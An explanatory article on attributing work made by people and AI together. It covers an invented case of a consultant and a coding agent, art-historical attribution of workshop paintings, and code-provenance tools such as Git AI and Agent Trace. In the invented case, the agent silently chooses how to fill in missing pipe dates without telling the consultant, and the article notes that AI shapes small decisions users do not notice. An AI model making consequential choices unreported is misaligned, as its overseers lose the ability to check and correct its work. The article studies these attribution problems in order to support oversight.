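# Verifying who did what in work made by people and AI together

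## What has to be established and what evidence there is

Verifying who did what in work made by people and AI together means finding out what the people contributed to a finished piece of work, what the AI system contributed, and how sure anyone can be of the answer. Reports, software, images and research results seldom show who did which part. The question most people ask first, how much the AI did, has several correct answers, which can differ widely.

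In an invented case, a water company hires a consultant to work out which of its 1,200 sections of pipe it should replace first. She uses an AI agent, which is a language model that can also run programs and edit files. She hands over a 20-page report with a spreadsheet and some code. The agent typed 6,800 of the report's 8,000 words and all 600 lines of the code. Four of the report's five findings came from the consultant's talks with the company's engineers. The fifth, which the agent found in the data, is that pipes in clay soil burst most often. The main recommendation depends on it. The consultant decided to rank pipes by the likely cost of a burst rather than by age. The agent decided how to fill in the missing installation dates of 200 pipes, and the consultant never noticed that this required a decision. Before handing over the work, she recalculated 30 rows of the spreadsheet by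 hand, but nobody read the code.

The AI wrote 85% of the report's words. It contributed a fifth of the findings, but that fifth mattered most. The human checked 30 of the 1,200 rows. The word "contribution" is too vague on its own, so each use needs to specify whether the contribution was to wording, ideas, decisions or checking.

Who makes a decision also depends on its size. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and sorted the decisions in each into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. A model sorted the decisions by reading the transcripts, so the figures are approximate, but the gap is too wide for sorting errors to explain. The consultant's case fits this pattern.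 She chose the ranking, and the agent chose how to treat missing dates, which could move a pipe far up or down the list.

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) examine AI-assisted proofs in information theory and argue against any percentage split. Time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance give very different figures, and the proof of a theorem can depend on a short lemma. They also separate where an idea came from and whether it was checked. If the consultant had spent a week testing the clay finding, the idea would still be the agent's, though a person had checked it. In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Xexéo (2026) also argues that no single scale is enough, because a passage can be AI-generated and fully reviewed, or well documented and hardly reviewed.

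Counting edits helps a little with this problem. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of student essays written with ChatGPT, includes a ratio that credits students for deleting the chatbot's words as well as for adding their own. The ratio doesn't measure planning or the effort of deciding whether to keep a paragraph. Research on correcting machine translation, reviewed in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), found that the size of a change doesn't reliably show how much judgment it took. The paper itself is about spoken descriptions of video for blind audiences, where an editor can change the timing or replace the synthetic voice without changing any words.

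### Two kinds of mixed text

Even the 85% figure is less reliable than it looks, because it includes both words the agent wrote from scratch and words it substituted for the consultant's. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a detector of AI editing, distinguishes the two cases.

In heterogeneous mixed text, either a person or an AI wrote each passage, so there are boundaries between their passages to find. Suppose the consultant wrote "The oldest pipes are not the ones that burst most often" and the agent added "Pipes laid in clay account for most of the recorded bursts." Each sentence has eleven words, so the agent wrote half of the text, and anyone who knows where the boundary lies will get the same result.

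In homogeneous mixed text, one party has rewritten the other's sentences. The consultant drafts, "Night pressure is too high. It wears out the joints on old pipes." The agent rewrites this as, "Pressure at night is excessive. It accelerates wear on the joints of older pipes." The AI share is 100% by words produced, since the agent produced all fourteen, 43% by new words, since six are not in her draft, and 0% by claims, since both are hers. All three counts are correct, but a percentage of AI words presupposes that each word has one author, and here no word does. One can still measure how far the rewriting moved the text from the draft, but that is a different quantity and needs a different name.

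Homogeneous text is not rare. Thai and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, which found that in about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked the model to work on text they had supplied.

### The production history and its traces

A deliverable's production history is everything that happened in making it, including drafts, prompts, edits and earlier AI outputs. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) also count the documents a system retrieved and the tools it called. All the questions above are about this history, but the examiner normally gets only its last item, the deliverable itself.

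Changing the history while keeping the product the same shows how much this matters. Suppose the consultant had never spoken to the engineers, but had asked a different chatbot for likely findings the evening before and pasted its reply into the agent's window as her outline. The report and the prompt on file would be identical, but four of the findings would have come from the chatbot. Amin and colleagues point out that a more capable model would not help, because it can learn which history is typical for such a text but not which one took place.

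The examiner therefore looks first for process records, meaning logs, revision histories and signed statements that date from the work itself. If the agent's session log survives in full, it holds each instruction the consultant typed and each file the agent changed. From it, the examiner could probably establish within a few minutes who dealt with the missing dates, which the report alone could not show. The search is urgent because people delete logs and software overwrites them, whereas the report's wording will stay the same. Records also make other evidence usable, since an examiner who knows which model the consultant used knows whose watermark to look for.

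Records have gaps. The agent's log does not show a phone call or the use of a second chatbot, for example. Schnell (2026) notes in *Who Wrote This?* that a valid signature does not prove that a record is true or complete. Even a full log has to be interpreted. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) presents a method for tracing who shaped the goals of a piece of work. The method requires the interaction log, so it cannot be used on the finished work alone, and its scores are estimates even with the log.

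A saved prompt alone is weaker evidence than the full log. It can show what somebody asked for and in how much detail, but not who composed the request.

The makers' own statements can cover work done away from a computer, but makers have a stake in what they say, and they forget. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that users misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it. Makers also never notice some of the AI's contributions. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes research suggesting that AI has limited influence on the broad direction of a task and more on small decisions that users do not always recognise. The consultant could therefore say in good faith that every decision was hers, even if AI had influenced some of them.

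A good statement of who did what describes each kind of contribution separately, as Schnell does for his or her own mathematical essay on AI-text detection. GPT-5.6 Pro linked the question to statistical decision theory, suggested structures and drafted portions of early versions. Schnell chose the problem and the examples, checked the literature, corrected the mathematics and rewrote most sections. An examiner can also question the maker in person. Asking the consultant why she ranked pipes by cost, and what would change if repair prices doubled, produces new evidence of whether she understands the work she signed, though it will not reconstruct how the work was made.

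### Evidence in the words themselves

When records are missing, a verifier has to rely more on the finished text, and using it as evidence takes some knowledge of how a language model writes.

A model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a made-up example, after "Pipes laid in clay tend to", it might give "crack" 0.40, "fail" 0.30, "burst" 0.15 and "leak" 0.05, with the remaining 0.10 spread over all the other tokens. The software then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next position. Because the draw is random, the same request can give a different answer each time.

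The calculation also works on text that the model did not write. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can feed in the consultant's own sentences and get the probability the model assigns to each token. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, "crack" has a surprisal of about 0.9 in the example and "leak" about 3.0. The surprisal of a whole passage is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

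A watermark is a statistical signal that a model's operator adds to text as the model generates it, for instance by biasing the random choice of tokens in a pattern that someone with the key can later detect. In principle, it can show that a particular system generated a passage, but not whose ideas the passage expresses. The absence of a watermark proves little, because the operator may not have used one or someone may have rewritten the text.

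Checking a text's style requires no cooperation from the operator. A detector is a program that estimates from the text alone whether, or how far, an AI wrote it. It can show only that the text resembles AI writing, mostly in wording, though Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, now ask models to judge prose and ideas separately. A text can resemble AI writing for reasons other than authorship. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, found that changing only the formatting could flip a detector's decision.

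The error that harms people most is the false positive, where human work is wrongly reported as made by an AI. Schnell gives an example with 10,000 essays, of which 100 are by an AI. If a detector catches 95% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones, it flags 95 essays correctly and 495 wrongly. About five out of six students with flagged essays are therefore innocent, even though the detector can fairly be called "95% accurate".

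That 5% is an illustration, and today's best systems do far better on standard tests. Desai and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 9,687 English texts of trusted human authorship, and it wrongly flagged one. At that rate, Schnell's example would have about one false accusation beside the 95 correct flags. On news articles newer than the models, however, the systems they tested flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that the commercial detector Pangram had classed as human. Some of those articles may have been AI-written, so these percentages are not exact error rates. But an error rate of 0.5% would produce about 50 false accusations in Schnell's example, and roughly one flag in three would be wrong. The examiner needs to know the error rate for texts like the one being examined, and roughly how common AI writing is among texts from the same source.

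### Who is asking

The water company, as client, is about to dig up streets, so it needs to know whether a competent person takes responsibility for the ranking and which parts nobody checked. It has little reason to care who typed the sentences. In this invented case, the unread code should worry it more than the 6,800 words.

A teacher who received the same report as coursework would ask whether the student used only the permitted help and understands the result. Schnell sets out the steps from a detector's output to a charge of cheating: the text resembles AI output, an AI produced it, this student used the AI, and this student broke the rules. Each step needs its own evidence, and the detector's output is relevant to the first two at most.

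Editors differ on what has to be established about a text written with AI. In August 2026 Pangram flagged an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller in the *Wall Street Journal* as entirely AI-generated, and Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's editorial pages, defended the piece by saying that what counted was whether it "reflects an author's original argument". A finding about wording can neither support nor refute that claim about ideas, and Gigot offered no chat logs or other evidence from the writing process. A journal editor who follows the IEEE guidance that Xexéo quotes would want to know which AI system was used, which sections contain its output and the level of use.

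The US Copyright Office considers whether a human controlled the expression, and it has concluded that merely supplying prompts does not make someone the author of the output. A court may care about only one decision. If a main bursts under a road because the agent guessed its age wrongly, the court will want to know who chose the rule for missing dates and whether the consultant could have seen that rule. Even a complete answer would not settle who is liable, because liability depends on duties that no log records.

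Finally, a safety reviewer asks how much work AI systems do with little human direction, and how well people oversee it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing regular figures on both. The choice of measure matters as much here as it did for the consultant. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026. For August, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development and that AI collaborates with people on over 90%, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Outsiders who want to test such figures depend on what the company will release. The evaluation organisation METR got extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could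 publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

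## How art historians divide a workshop painting between master and assistants

Art historians have been working out who did what in joint work for well over a century. In Europe between about 1400 and 1700, a successful painter usually ran a workshop where apprentices and paid assistants did some of the work, and he sold the pictures under his own name. Scholars look for the master's hand, where a "hand" is one maker's recognisable way of working. A picture is autograph if the named artist made it personally, and connoisseurship is the skill of recognising a hand from experience. Scholars have reversed many of their own attributions, so an examiner of AI-assisted work can learn from the field's mistakes as well as its methods.

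### How workshops shared out the work

The National Gallery of Art's *Issues of Attribution in the Rembrandt Workshop*, an essay on the museum's own collection, describes several ways Rembrandt could have used assistants. He could have given one a drawing or oil sketch to turn into a painting, or laid in the composition himself and let the assistant finish it. He could have painted a sitter's face and left the clothes and hands to someone else. He almost certainly retouched his pupils' pictures too. If he supplied a sketch, the idea was his even though the assistant may have applied all the paint, whereas a picture he only retouched may have been the pupil's idea.

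Like heterogeneous mixed text, a portrait with a master's face and an assistant's hands has a boundary to find. RKD's *Frans Hals and his workshop*, a study from the Netherlands Institute for Art History, finds one at the edge of the ruff in a 1644 portrait of the preacher Conradus Viëtor. Hals's thin diagonal strokes model the face, but the ruff, dress and hands are flat and hesitant. Those areas had once led the study's author to reject the whole picture, but he reconsidered after seeing it cleaned in 2008. An engraving from about 1657 shows the same awkward hands, so they are not the work of a later restorer. Buyers of the time may not have minded the assistant's part. The study quotes the art historian Anna Tummers, who concludes that a work could count as a master's if an assistant made it to his design and under his supervision.

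Rubens ran a much larger operation in Antwerp. Otto Sperling, a student who visited it, described a hall where many young painters worked on pictures that Rubens had sketched in chalk with a few touches of colour and would later finish himself. Büttner (2017), in *The Hands of Rubens*, doubts that the account is accurate but takes it as good evidence of how Rubens presented himself. Liedtke (2004), in *Rembrandt's 'Workshop' revisited*, suggests that Rubens may have painted only a tenth of the brushstrokes in such a picture, but that this tenth was the final surface of a composition he had invented. The percentage of brushstrokes is a poor guide to his contribution, just as the percentage of words was a poor guide in the case of the consultant's report.

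Some pictures from Rembrandt's workshop carry a written note of what he did. Four etched heads of 1635, based on designs by Jan Lievens, bear the words "Rembrandt retouched". A large *Abraham's Sacrifice* in Munich, a second version of a picture he had painted the year before, is inscribed "Rembrandt, changed. And painted over. 1636". Despite this note, experts disagree about how much of the Munich picture he painted. The conservator Hubert von Sonnenburg cleaned it in 1986 and concluded that a pupil had painted it after Rembrandt's design, and that Rembrandt had then made a few corrections, including strokes on Isaac's body and loincloth and on the angel's hair and wing. On his account, the picture is closer to homogeneous mixed text, because the master's strokes lie over the pupil's and reshape them. The Rembrandt Research Project, a Dutch team that began in 1968 to sort Rembrandt's own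 paintings from the rest, saw almost no sign of him in it. Liedtke, who reports both opinions, thinks an assistant probably wrote the inscription.

A 1656 inventory of Rembrandt's possessions lists six more paintings as retouched by him. The National Gallery of Art counts them as evidence of collaboration. Liedtke objects that five are still lifes, which neither Rembrandt nor his assistants are known for, and that Rembrandt may have retouched the sixth only to correct a pupil's exercise. The word "retouched" fits both a teacher's correction and a joint product made for sale.

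### Contracts and letters

On 11 June 1445 a religious confraternity in Borgo San Sepolcro commissioned an altarpiece from Piero della Francesca, on condition that no other painter put a hand to the brush. Baxandall prints the Latin clause in *Pittura ed esperienze sociali nell'Italia del Quattrocento*. Piero promised the work within three years and took about twenty. According to Finestre sull'Arte's *Tradition and modernity*, the confraternity reprimanded him in 1454 and accepted some work by assistants despite the clause. The contract is therefore weak evidence of who painted the panels, though it is good evidence of what the confraternity wanted to buy. A client's written ban on AI is likewise weak evidence that no AI was used.

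Luca Signorelli's 1499 contract for frescoes in Orvieto cathedral required him to paint all the figures in the vaults himself, above all their faces and everything from the waist up. He also had to mix all the colours, and nobody could paint unless he was there. The contract thus distinguished the work he had to do himself from the work he could supervise, which few statements about the use of AI do as specifically.

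The reason for this care was money. Baxandall describes how clients in this period spent less of their budget on gold and costly blue pigment and more on skill, which meant the master's time. The Vatican's accounts for 1447 give yearly rates of 200 florins for Fra Angelico, 84 for his chief assistant Benozzo Gozzoli and 12 for each of two juniors. These accounts are a true process record because clerks made them during the work. They establish who was on the job and what each man was paid, but not who painted which figure.

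Rubens gave more detail than any contract by describing his share in particular pictures. In April 1618 he offered paintings to Sir Dudley Carleton, the British ambassador in The Hague, in exchange for Carleton's ancient marbles, and graded each picture by his part in it. *Prometheus Bound, 1611-1612 by Peter Paul Rubens*, a web page about one of them, quotes his entry for it: "Original by my hand the eagle done by Snyders." Frans Snyders specialized in animals. In May Rubens told Carleton that he had employed another specialist to finish the landscapes, as he usually did.

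Rubens was selling, so he had a reason to exaggerate how much he had painted. He wrote to another correspondent, William Trumbull, that a picture would be worth twice as much if he had done all the work himself. His remark about the eagle is therefore more believable than his claim to the rest, since the remark seems to go against his interest. But it may not have lowered the price much. Büttner notes that a well-known specialist's share could raise the value of a picture.

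A buyer who doubted a statement about who painted a work had to look at the painting. Domenico Ghirlandaio's 1485 Florentine contract for the *Adoration of the Magi*, included in SUNY Oneonta's *artist contracts*, required him to paint the panel "all with his own hand" for 115 florins. The friar who drew up the contract could ask anyone he liked about the workmanship and reduce the price if he thought the panel was worth less.

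### Judging by eye

In the 1870s the Italian critic Giovanni Morelli argued that painters can be identified by details they paint from habit, such as ears and hands. A pupil who carefully copies a master's faces may still paint an ear in his usual way. The method needs caution with workshop pictures, because a busy master might delegate the hands. An assistant probably painted the hands in Rembrandt's 1633 portrait of the preacher Johannes Uyttenbogaert, so anyone who judged the whole portrait by them would wrongly conclude that Rembrandt didn't paint the face either.

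Max Friedländer, the leading authority on early Netherlandish painting, distrusted this kind of analysis. He described his method as looking at a picture once and declaring it to be by Memling, with a certainty that came only from the impression of the whole. Van de Wetering (2008), in *Connoisseurship and Rembrandt's Paintings*, compares this to recognising an acquaintance across a street, but notes that the comparison fails because a connoisseur has usually learned to recognise the painter only from pictures that somebody else attributed to him. If some of those attributions are wrong, the connoisseur's standard is wrong too. Scholars long treated the *Man with the Golden Helmet* in Berlin as one of Rembrandt's greatest works, but most now reject the attribution, which means that everyone who learned what a Rembrandt looks like partly from that picture learned something false.

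Van de Wetering states that only about half of Friedländer's attributions in his own field have lasted. He cites no count to support this, and an attribution can last without being right, because later experts may repeat the error. The catalogues of Rembrandt's paintings show more fully how far experts have disagreed. The figures in this table come from Van de Wetering, the National Gallery of Art and Grosvenor's column *Who will rule Rembrandtland?* (*The Art Newspaper*, 2024).

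| Date | Who made the selection | Paintings accepted as Rembrandt's |
|---|---|---|
| 1836 | John Smith | 614 |
| 1905 | Wilhelm von Bode | 595 |
| 1909 and 1921 | Wilhelm Valentiner | 714 |
| 1935 | Abraham Bredius | 611 |
| 1966 | Kurt Bauch | 562 |
| 1968 | Horst Gerson | 420 |
| 1980s | Rembrandt Research Project, early volumes | about 250 |
| 1986 | Christian Tümpel | 285 |
| 1992 | Leonard Slatkes | 315 |
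| 2015 | Rembrandt Research Project, final volume | about 350 |

Scholars disagreed more than the totals suggest. Smith's and Bode's totals are nearly equal, but Bode rejected many of Smith's pictures and added almost as many new ones. Scholars who closely analyzed how the paint was handled also disagreed. Claus Grimm and the Project both used this method, but Grimm's list was shorter than the Project's early one and very different from it.

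### Wood, canvas and paint

Tree-ring dating is a laboratory method for dating the wood in a panel. Growth rings vary in width from year to year, so a specialist can match their sequence against dated reference series to find the earliest year in which the tree could have been felled. A tree felled after a painter's death rules that painter out, but an early enough date leaves everyone who was working at the time as a possibility. Specialists can also recognise panels from the same trunk, which suggests that the panels passed through the same workshop.

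Tree-ring results can be less firm than they sound. In *Rembrandt?*, Pottasch, Vandivere and colleagues (2025) compared five studies of heads by Rembrandt and artists around him. Three tree-ring specialists examined the panel of one, the *Head of a Bearded Man* in Oxford. Two gave 1568 or 1569 as the tree's earliest felling date and north-eastern France as its origin, while the third, Peter Klein, gave 1618 and the Baltic. The panel is small and thin, which makes it hard to analyse. Klein also concluded that it came from the same tree as the panels of two other pictures, the *Andromeda* in The Hague, which is securely attributed to Rembrandt, and one attributed to a follower of Jan Lievens. Lievens probably shared a studio with Rembrandt, so even if Klein is right, the *Head* could have come from either artist's circle.

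Canvas and ground provide similar evidence. The density and pattern of the threads can show that two canvases came from the same bolt, and a cross-section of a tiny sample shows what the ground, the painter's first coating, was made of. The art historian Christopher Brown had called a painted head in Copenhagen a mediocre copy after Rembrandt's *Knight with a Falcon* in Gothenburg. Van de Wetering replied that its canvas comes from the same bolt as the *Knight*, and that it has a quartz ground found only in pictures by Rembrandt and his workshop associates. This rules out a later copyist, but not another painter in the workshop. To attribute the head to Rembrandt himself, Van de Wetering had to rely on how it was painted. He argued that a weak copyist was unlikely to have turned and tilted the head, which is harder to draw, and done it in twenty or thirty strokes. He adds that the viewpoints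 of the two pictures are too close together for two painters sitting side by side. But a pupil could have taken the same seat on another day.

X-rays and infrared reveal how a picture developed. X-rays pick up dense pigments such as lead white, and can show an abandoned figure under the visible one. Infrared picks up carbon, including drawing under the paint. In 1998 an infrared image of the *Portrait of Rembrandt with a Gorget* in The Hague revealed a detailed underdrawing, which seemed unlike Rembrandt. After further research, scholars reclassified the picture as a studio copy and recognised a version in Nuremberg as the original. Pottasch and colleagues explain that researchers with better cameras have since found underdrawing in other works linked to Rembrandt, so it is now weaker evidence against his authorship. In the Oxford head, the artist seems to have used the lines to work out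 where to put the nose and nostrils, which suggests invention rather than copying. But pupils could invent as well, and the museum still attributes the head to the workshop.

All these methods have trouble separating the master's work from his assistants', because they took their panels and canvases from one stock, prepared them by the same recipes and built up paint in the way the master taught. When the Project began, its members expected to find many later imitations, which laboratory tests are good at catching, but they found hardly any. Nearly all the doubtful pictures could have come from Rembrandt's own workshop, so the remaining question was whether he or an assistant had painted them, and material evidence is least useful for that. Krzyżagorska-Pisarek, a historian of the Project, quotes its later view that tests can sometimes prove that Rembrandt did not paint a picture but can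 never prove that he did.

### The Rembrandt Research Project

Because laboratory tests could not settle the attributions, the team fell back on style and tried to make its judgments more rigorous. In its first three volumes, published between 1982 and 1989, it put paintings in class A if it accepted them, B if it could not decide and C if it rejected them. It had no separate class for pictures that Rembrandt had begun and an assistant had finished. The team discussed a few such cases but concluded that one person had usually painted the whole of each portrait. Liedtke asks why a busy master would sell his own paintings and his pupils' paintings but almost never paintings they had made together, when Rubens and many others routinely sold such joint work.

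The classes also affected what the team inferred about the workshop. After rejecting many Rembrandt-like pictures from the early 1630s, the team supposed that Rembrandt must have had more assistants than the documents record. Brown called this a circular argument. Grosvenor describes similar reasoning about signatures. When the team rejected genuinely signed pictures because of their style, it proposed that Rembrandt had signed his assistants' work. Grosvenor says no evidence from the time supports this, but the National Gallery of Art calls the practice documented. Even if Rembrandt did sometimes sign assistants' work, this explanation meant the team could keep its judgments of style despite evidence that could have corrected them.

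One small panel did much to change the Project's method. The Project's first volume rejected the *Head of an Old Man in a Cap*, now in Kingston, Ontario, because the paint seemed too rough for the young Rembrandt. Ernst van de Wetering, who had joined the team as an assistant, published a dissent in the same entry. He pointed to Jan van Vliet's old print after the painting, which names Rembrandt as the inventor of the composition. Strictly, the print is evidence of who devised the composition, not of who painted the panel. But researchers later established how closely Van Vliet and Rembrandt had worked together, and the Project accepted the picture in 2005. According to Pottasch and colleagues, its authenticity is no longer in doubt. The team had assumed that Rembrandt's style developed steadily and had given that assumption more weight than the print.

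Van de Wetering took charge in 1993, when four senior members left, and he dropped the three classes. He looked instead for independent facts that supported the same conclusion, none of them decisive alone. He compared this to the reasoning of Thomas Bayes, whose eighteenth-century theorem underlies the likelihood ratios that forensic examiners use today. He had also lost faith in unanimous verdicts, because experts who have learned from the same wrongly attributed pictures can all make the same mistake.

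Under Van de Wetering, the number of accepted paintings rose by about a hundred. His method addresses real faults in the old one, but the rise does not prove that it is better. Nobody has a list of correct attributions to check either total against, and for most of those years Van de Wetering was judging reversals he had argued for himself.

### The *Girl in a Picture Frame*

The new method was tested publicly in 2006, when exhibitions in Amsterdam and Berlin showed the *Girl in a Picture Frame* from the Royal Castle in Warsaw as Rembrandt's own work. The picture bears his signature and the date 1641. Scholars had lacked access to it since the Second World War, and the Project's members had examined it in three sessions of several days each.

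At a symposium in Berlin, Walter Liedtke attributed the Warsaw girl instead to Rembrandt's pupil Samuel van Hoogstraten, because it resembled a painting in St Petersburg that scholars give to Van Hoogstraten. Brown wrote in a review that the question must remain open. The painting strongly reminded him of a similarly posed girl in Chicago, which he considered Van Hoogstraten's, and he saw differences from Rembrandt's undisputed portrait of Agatha Bas, who also stands in a painted frame. This account of both objections comes from Van de Wetering's reply, and he is hardly neutral. As he presents them, they rest on how much the painting resembles other pictures.

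His own argument starts with the wood of the *Girl*, which is poplar, a wood Dutch workshops hardly ever used. Eight paintings he accepts as Rembrandt's are on poplar, all from around 1640, and he infers that Rembrandt bought a batch of panels in about 1639. The eight include the *Girl* and another Warsaw picture, the *Scholar at a Desk*, so only the other six are independent support. They are still strong evidence that the *Girl* came from Rembrandt's workshop at about the right date, but they cannot show who painted it, since Rembrandt sometimes had an assistant's help on these panels.

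The date of 1641 then counts against Van Hoogstraten. He was born in 1627, so he was at most fourteen that year, and he came to the workshop in 1642 at the earliest, more probably in 1643.

Van de Wetering himself raises another possibility. An X-ray image shows an unfinished portrait of a woman in a large ruff beneath the girl, and Van Hoogstraten could have painted over it a year or two later and added a false date. But the *Scholar* is the same size, is on the same unusual wood and is also dated 1641, and a collector owned the two as a pair in 1769. Karin Groen also analysed paint samples from the signature on the *Girl* and found that nobody could have added the signature much later.

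The signature test shows that the signature was not added much later, which rules out a later forger but not a pupil in 1643. The link to the *Scholar* makes a false date unlikely, although the two paintings were first recorded as a pair 128 years after they were made. The case against attributing the painting to Van Hoogstraten is still good, because a supporter would have to explain away the date, the pairing and the clumsiness of his earliest dated works.

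Excluding one pupil does not prove that Rembrandt painted the picture. Ferdinand Bol stayed in the workshop until about 1641, and the Polish art historian Antoni Ziemba once suggested him. Ziemba withdrew the suggestion after seeing the picture cleaned, but neither the wood nor the date rules Bol out. Van de Wetering argues from the way the painting shows movement. The girl is moving forward. Her earring swings, long curved scratches in the wet paint make her sleeve seem to move, and her thumb touches the frame while four fingers hover above it. Rembrandt was preoccupied with movement in those years, and his former pupils left it out of their own pictures of this type. Other people can check these observations, which was never possible with Friedländer's glance. But they bear most directly on who had the idea for the picture. The claim that Rembrandt also painted every part still depends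 on a judgment by eye.

### Museum labels and AI

Museum labels can show whether a master worked on a painting. The National Gallery of Art uses "Rembrandt van Rijn and Workshop" when stylistic evidence indicates that he helped paint the picture. "Rembrandt Workshop" means the museum has found none of his brushwork in the final image, though he may have contributed in some other way. If a particular assistant seems likely, the museum adds the name in brackets, as in "Rembrandt Workshop (Probably Constantijn van Renesse)". It uses "Follower of" and "Style of" for pictures less closely connected to the master.

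Grosvenor would like "attributed to Rembrandt" to be used more often. That phrase means it is uncertain who made a picture, whereas "and Workshop" means several people did. A good finding about AI needs to make the same distinction, because "the consultant probably wrote this page" could be true when "the consultant and an agent wrote this page" is false, and vice versa. The wording also affects the price. Christie's sold an *Adoration of the Kings* as "Circle of Rembrandt" for £732,000 in 2021, and Sotheby's sold it as a Rembrandt for £10.9 million two years later.

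Much of this method also applies to work made with AI. An examiner can distinguish the parts a person made from those the person only supervised, as Signorelli's contract did, and can look for documents before judging style. The Project's experience also shows the risk of classifying work only as "human" or "AI". Examiners of AI work have one advantage, because they can produce test pieces whose makers they know and measure how often a method is right. This is seldom possible with seventeenth-century paintings, whether the judge is a connoisseur or a program that analyses brushwork.

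Quality is a less reliable clue to who did what when AI is involved. Van de Wetering can treat a subtle piece of foreshortening as a sign of the master because Rembrandt was better than his pupils. The person who signs an AI-assisted report may be worse than the system at some of the work in it. The agent probably wrote the best code in the consultant's files, and the consultant may well have written an awkward paragraph herself.

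The main difference is that a shared style reveals less about who worked together when people use AI. Rembrandt's pupils learned to paint like him in the same building, with the same stock of materials, so their imitation hides the individual pupil but can be traced to a single workshop. One AI model writes for millions of people who have never met. If the water company found the same phrases in the consultant's report and a competitor's, it could suspect that both firms had used the same model, but it would have no reason to think they had worked together. Poplar, by contrast, was useful evidence in the Warsaw case because so few other Dutch painters used it.

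## Collecting the records made while the work was done

Records of how software was made can be more specific than the Vatican's accounts for Fra Angelico's team, because programmers keep successive versions of their code and several tools now record which lines an AI agent wrote. Writing and image tools keep comparable records, but a lot of work still leaves none.

### Who wrote each line of code

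Most programmers use git to save versions of a project. Each saved version, called a commit, has a name, a date and a short message. The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file and the name on that commit. The name normally comes from the settings of the computer where somebody made the commit. If an agent writes ten lines and the consultant commits them, `git blame` shows her name, as if she had typed them.

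Suppose those ten lines in the consultant's project are a function in dates.py that fills in missing installation dates. Lines 1 to 5 collect the dates of neighbouring pipes, and lines 6 to 10 average them. The consultant commits the function without reading it. After the handover, a programmer at the water company decides that an average is too optimistic, rewrites lines 6 to 10 by hand to use the oldest neighbouring date, and commits the change. Git blame now lists the consultant for lines 1 to 5 and the programmer for lines 6 to 10, but doesn't list the agent.

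Git AI, an open-source extension to git, closes this gap by having agents report their own edits. Its developers explained the method when they released Git AI 1.0. Just before the agent edits dates.py, Git AI takes a snapshot of the file and credits every change since the previous snapshot to a human. Immediately after the agent writes its ten lines, Git AI takes a second snapshot and credits the difference to the agent. When the consultant commits, Git AI condenses the snapshots into a list of line numbers and saves it as a git note, text attached to a commit without changing the commit. The note lists lines 1 to 10 under the agent's session, along with the model, the human author and a link to the conversation.

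If the programmer also has Git AI, the second commit gets its own note, which lists no agent session for lines 6 to 10. To show who wrote each line, Git AI runs git blame to find the commit the line came from, then looks up the line in that commit's note. It finds lines 1 to 5 in the consultant's note and credits them to the agent, but finds no agent for lines 6 to 10, so it credits those to the programmer.

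The order of events affects how much an examiner can recover. Anyone can compare the two commits and see that a person replaced the averaging rule. If the programmer had rewritten the lines before the first commit, the agent's version would survive only in the conversation log.

Notes are easy to lose, because each one belongs to a particular commit and programmers often replace old commits with new ones. A rebase replays a series of commits on top of newer work, and a squash merge combines several commits into one. After a rebase, Git AI goes through the new commits in order, matches their lines to the old attributions and writes new notes. For a squash merge it combines the old attributions, so it should still attribute lines 1 to 5 to the agent. The current documentation for Git AI lists some known gaps, including `git mv`, which moves or renames files. Plain git doesn't include the notes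 when it copies a project, so an examiner who uses it has to fetch them separately.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for the record itself, meant to let different tools read each other's attributions. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in agents. A record of the agent's original ten lines would have these fields:

| Field | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| version, id, timestamp | The format's version, a unique identifier and the time of recording | The day the agent wrote the function |
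| vcs | The version-control system and the commit | git, the consultant's commit |
| tool | The name and version of the program that generated the code | The consultant's agent |
| files | The path of each file, with the conversations that contributed to it | dates.py |
| url, related | Links to the conversation, session or prompt | The consultant's session |
| contributor | "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown", and the model's name | "ai" |
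| ranges | First and last line, with an optional hash of the content | 1 to 10 |
| metadata | Anything else the tool's maker wants to add | A confidence score |

A hash is a short code computed from the content, so a program can recognise the same lines after someone moves them. The programmer's rewrite changes the content of lines 1 to 10, so the hash no longer matches. The standard's main method, running git blame and looking up the record for the commit it returns, still works. For lines 6 to 10, git blame returns the programmer's commit, and a tool could reasonably label those lines "human" or "mixed". Cursor defines "mixed" as AI output edited by a human or human code edited by AI, so that label would not show who wrote the lines first. The draft also lets each tool's maker decide how to handle storage and rebases. It is rough in places, and the version number in its sample record breaks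 the format's own rule for version numbers.

*Agent Blame* (Varadarajan, 2026) describes a tool that separates human from AI work differently. It stores a hash of every line an agent writes and credits the agent only if the committed line is identical apart from spacing. If the programmer had only renamed a variable in each of the last five lines, all five would count as human. The designers chose this rule because they consider it worse to label a person's work as AI than to miss some AI work. However, it also lets programmers take credit for an agent's lines by renaming variables.

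All these systems record who produced the lines, so they record contributions to wording. If the programmer had reworded lines 6 to 10 but kept the average, Git AI would have credited those five lines to the programmer, although the decision about missing dates would still have been the agent's. The systems also depend on the agent's report. If the programmer had copied the new lines from a chatbot in a browser, Git AI would have credited them to a human because no agent had reported writing them.

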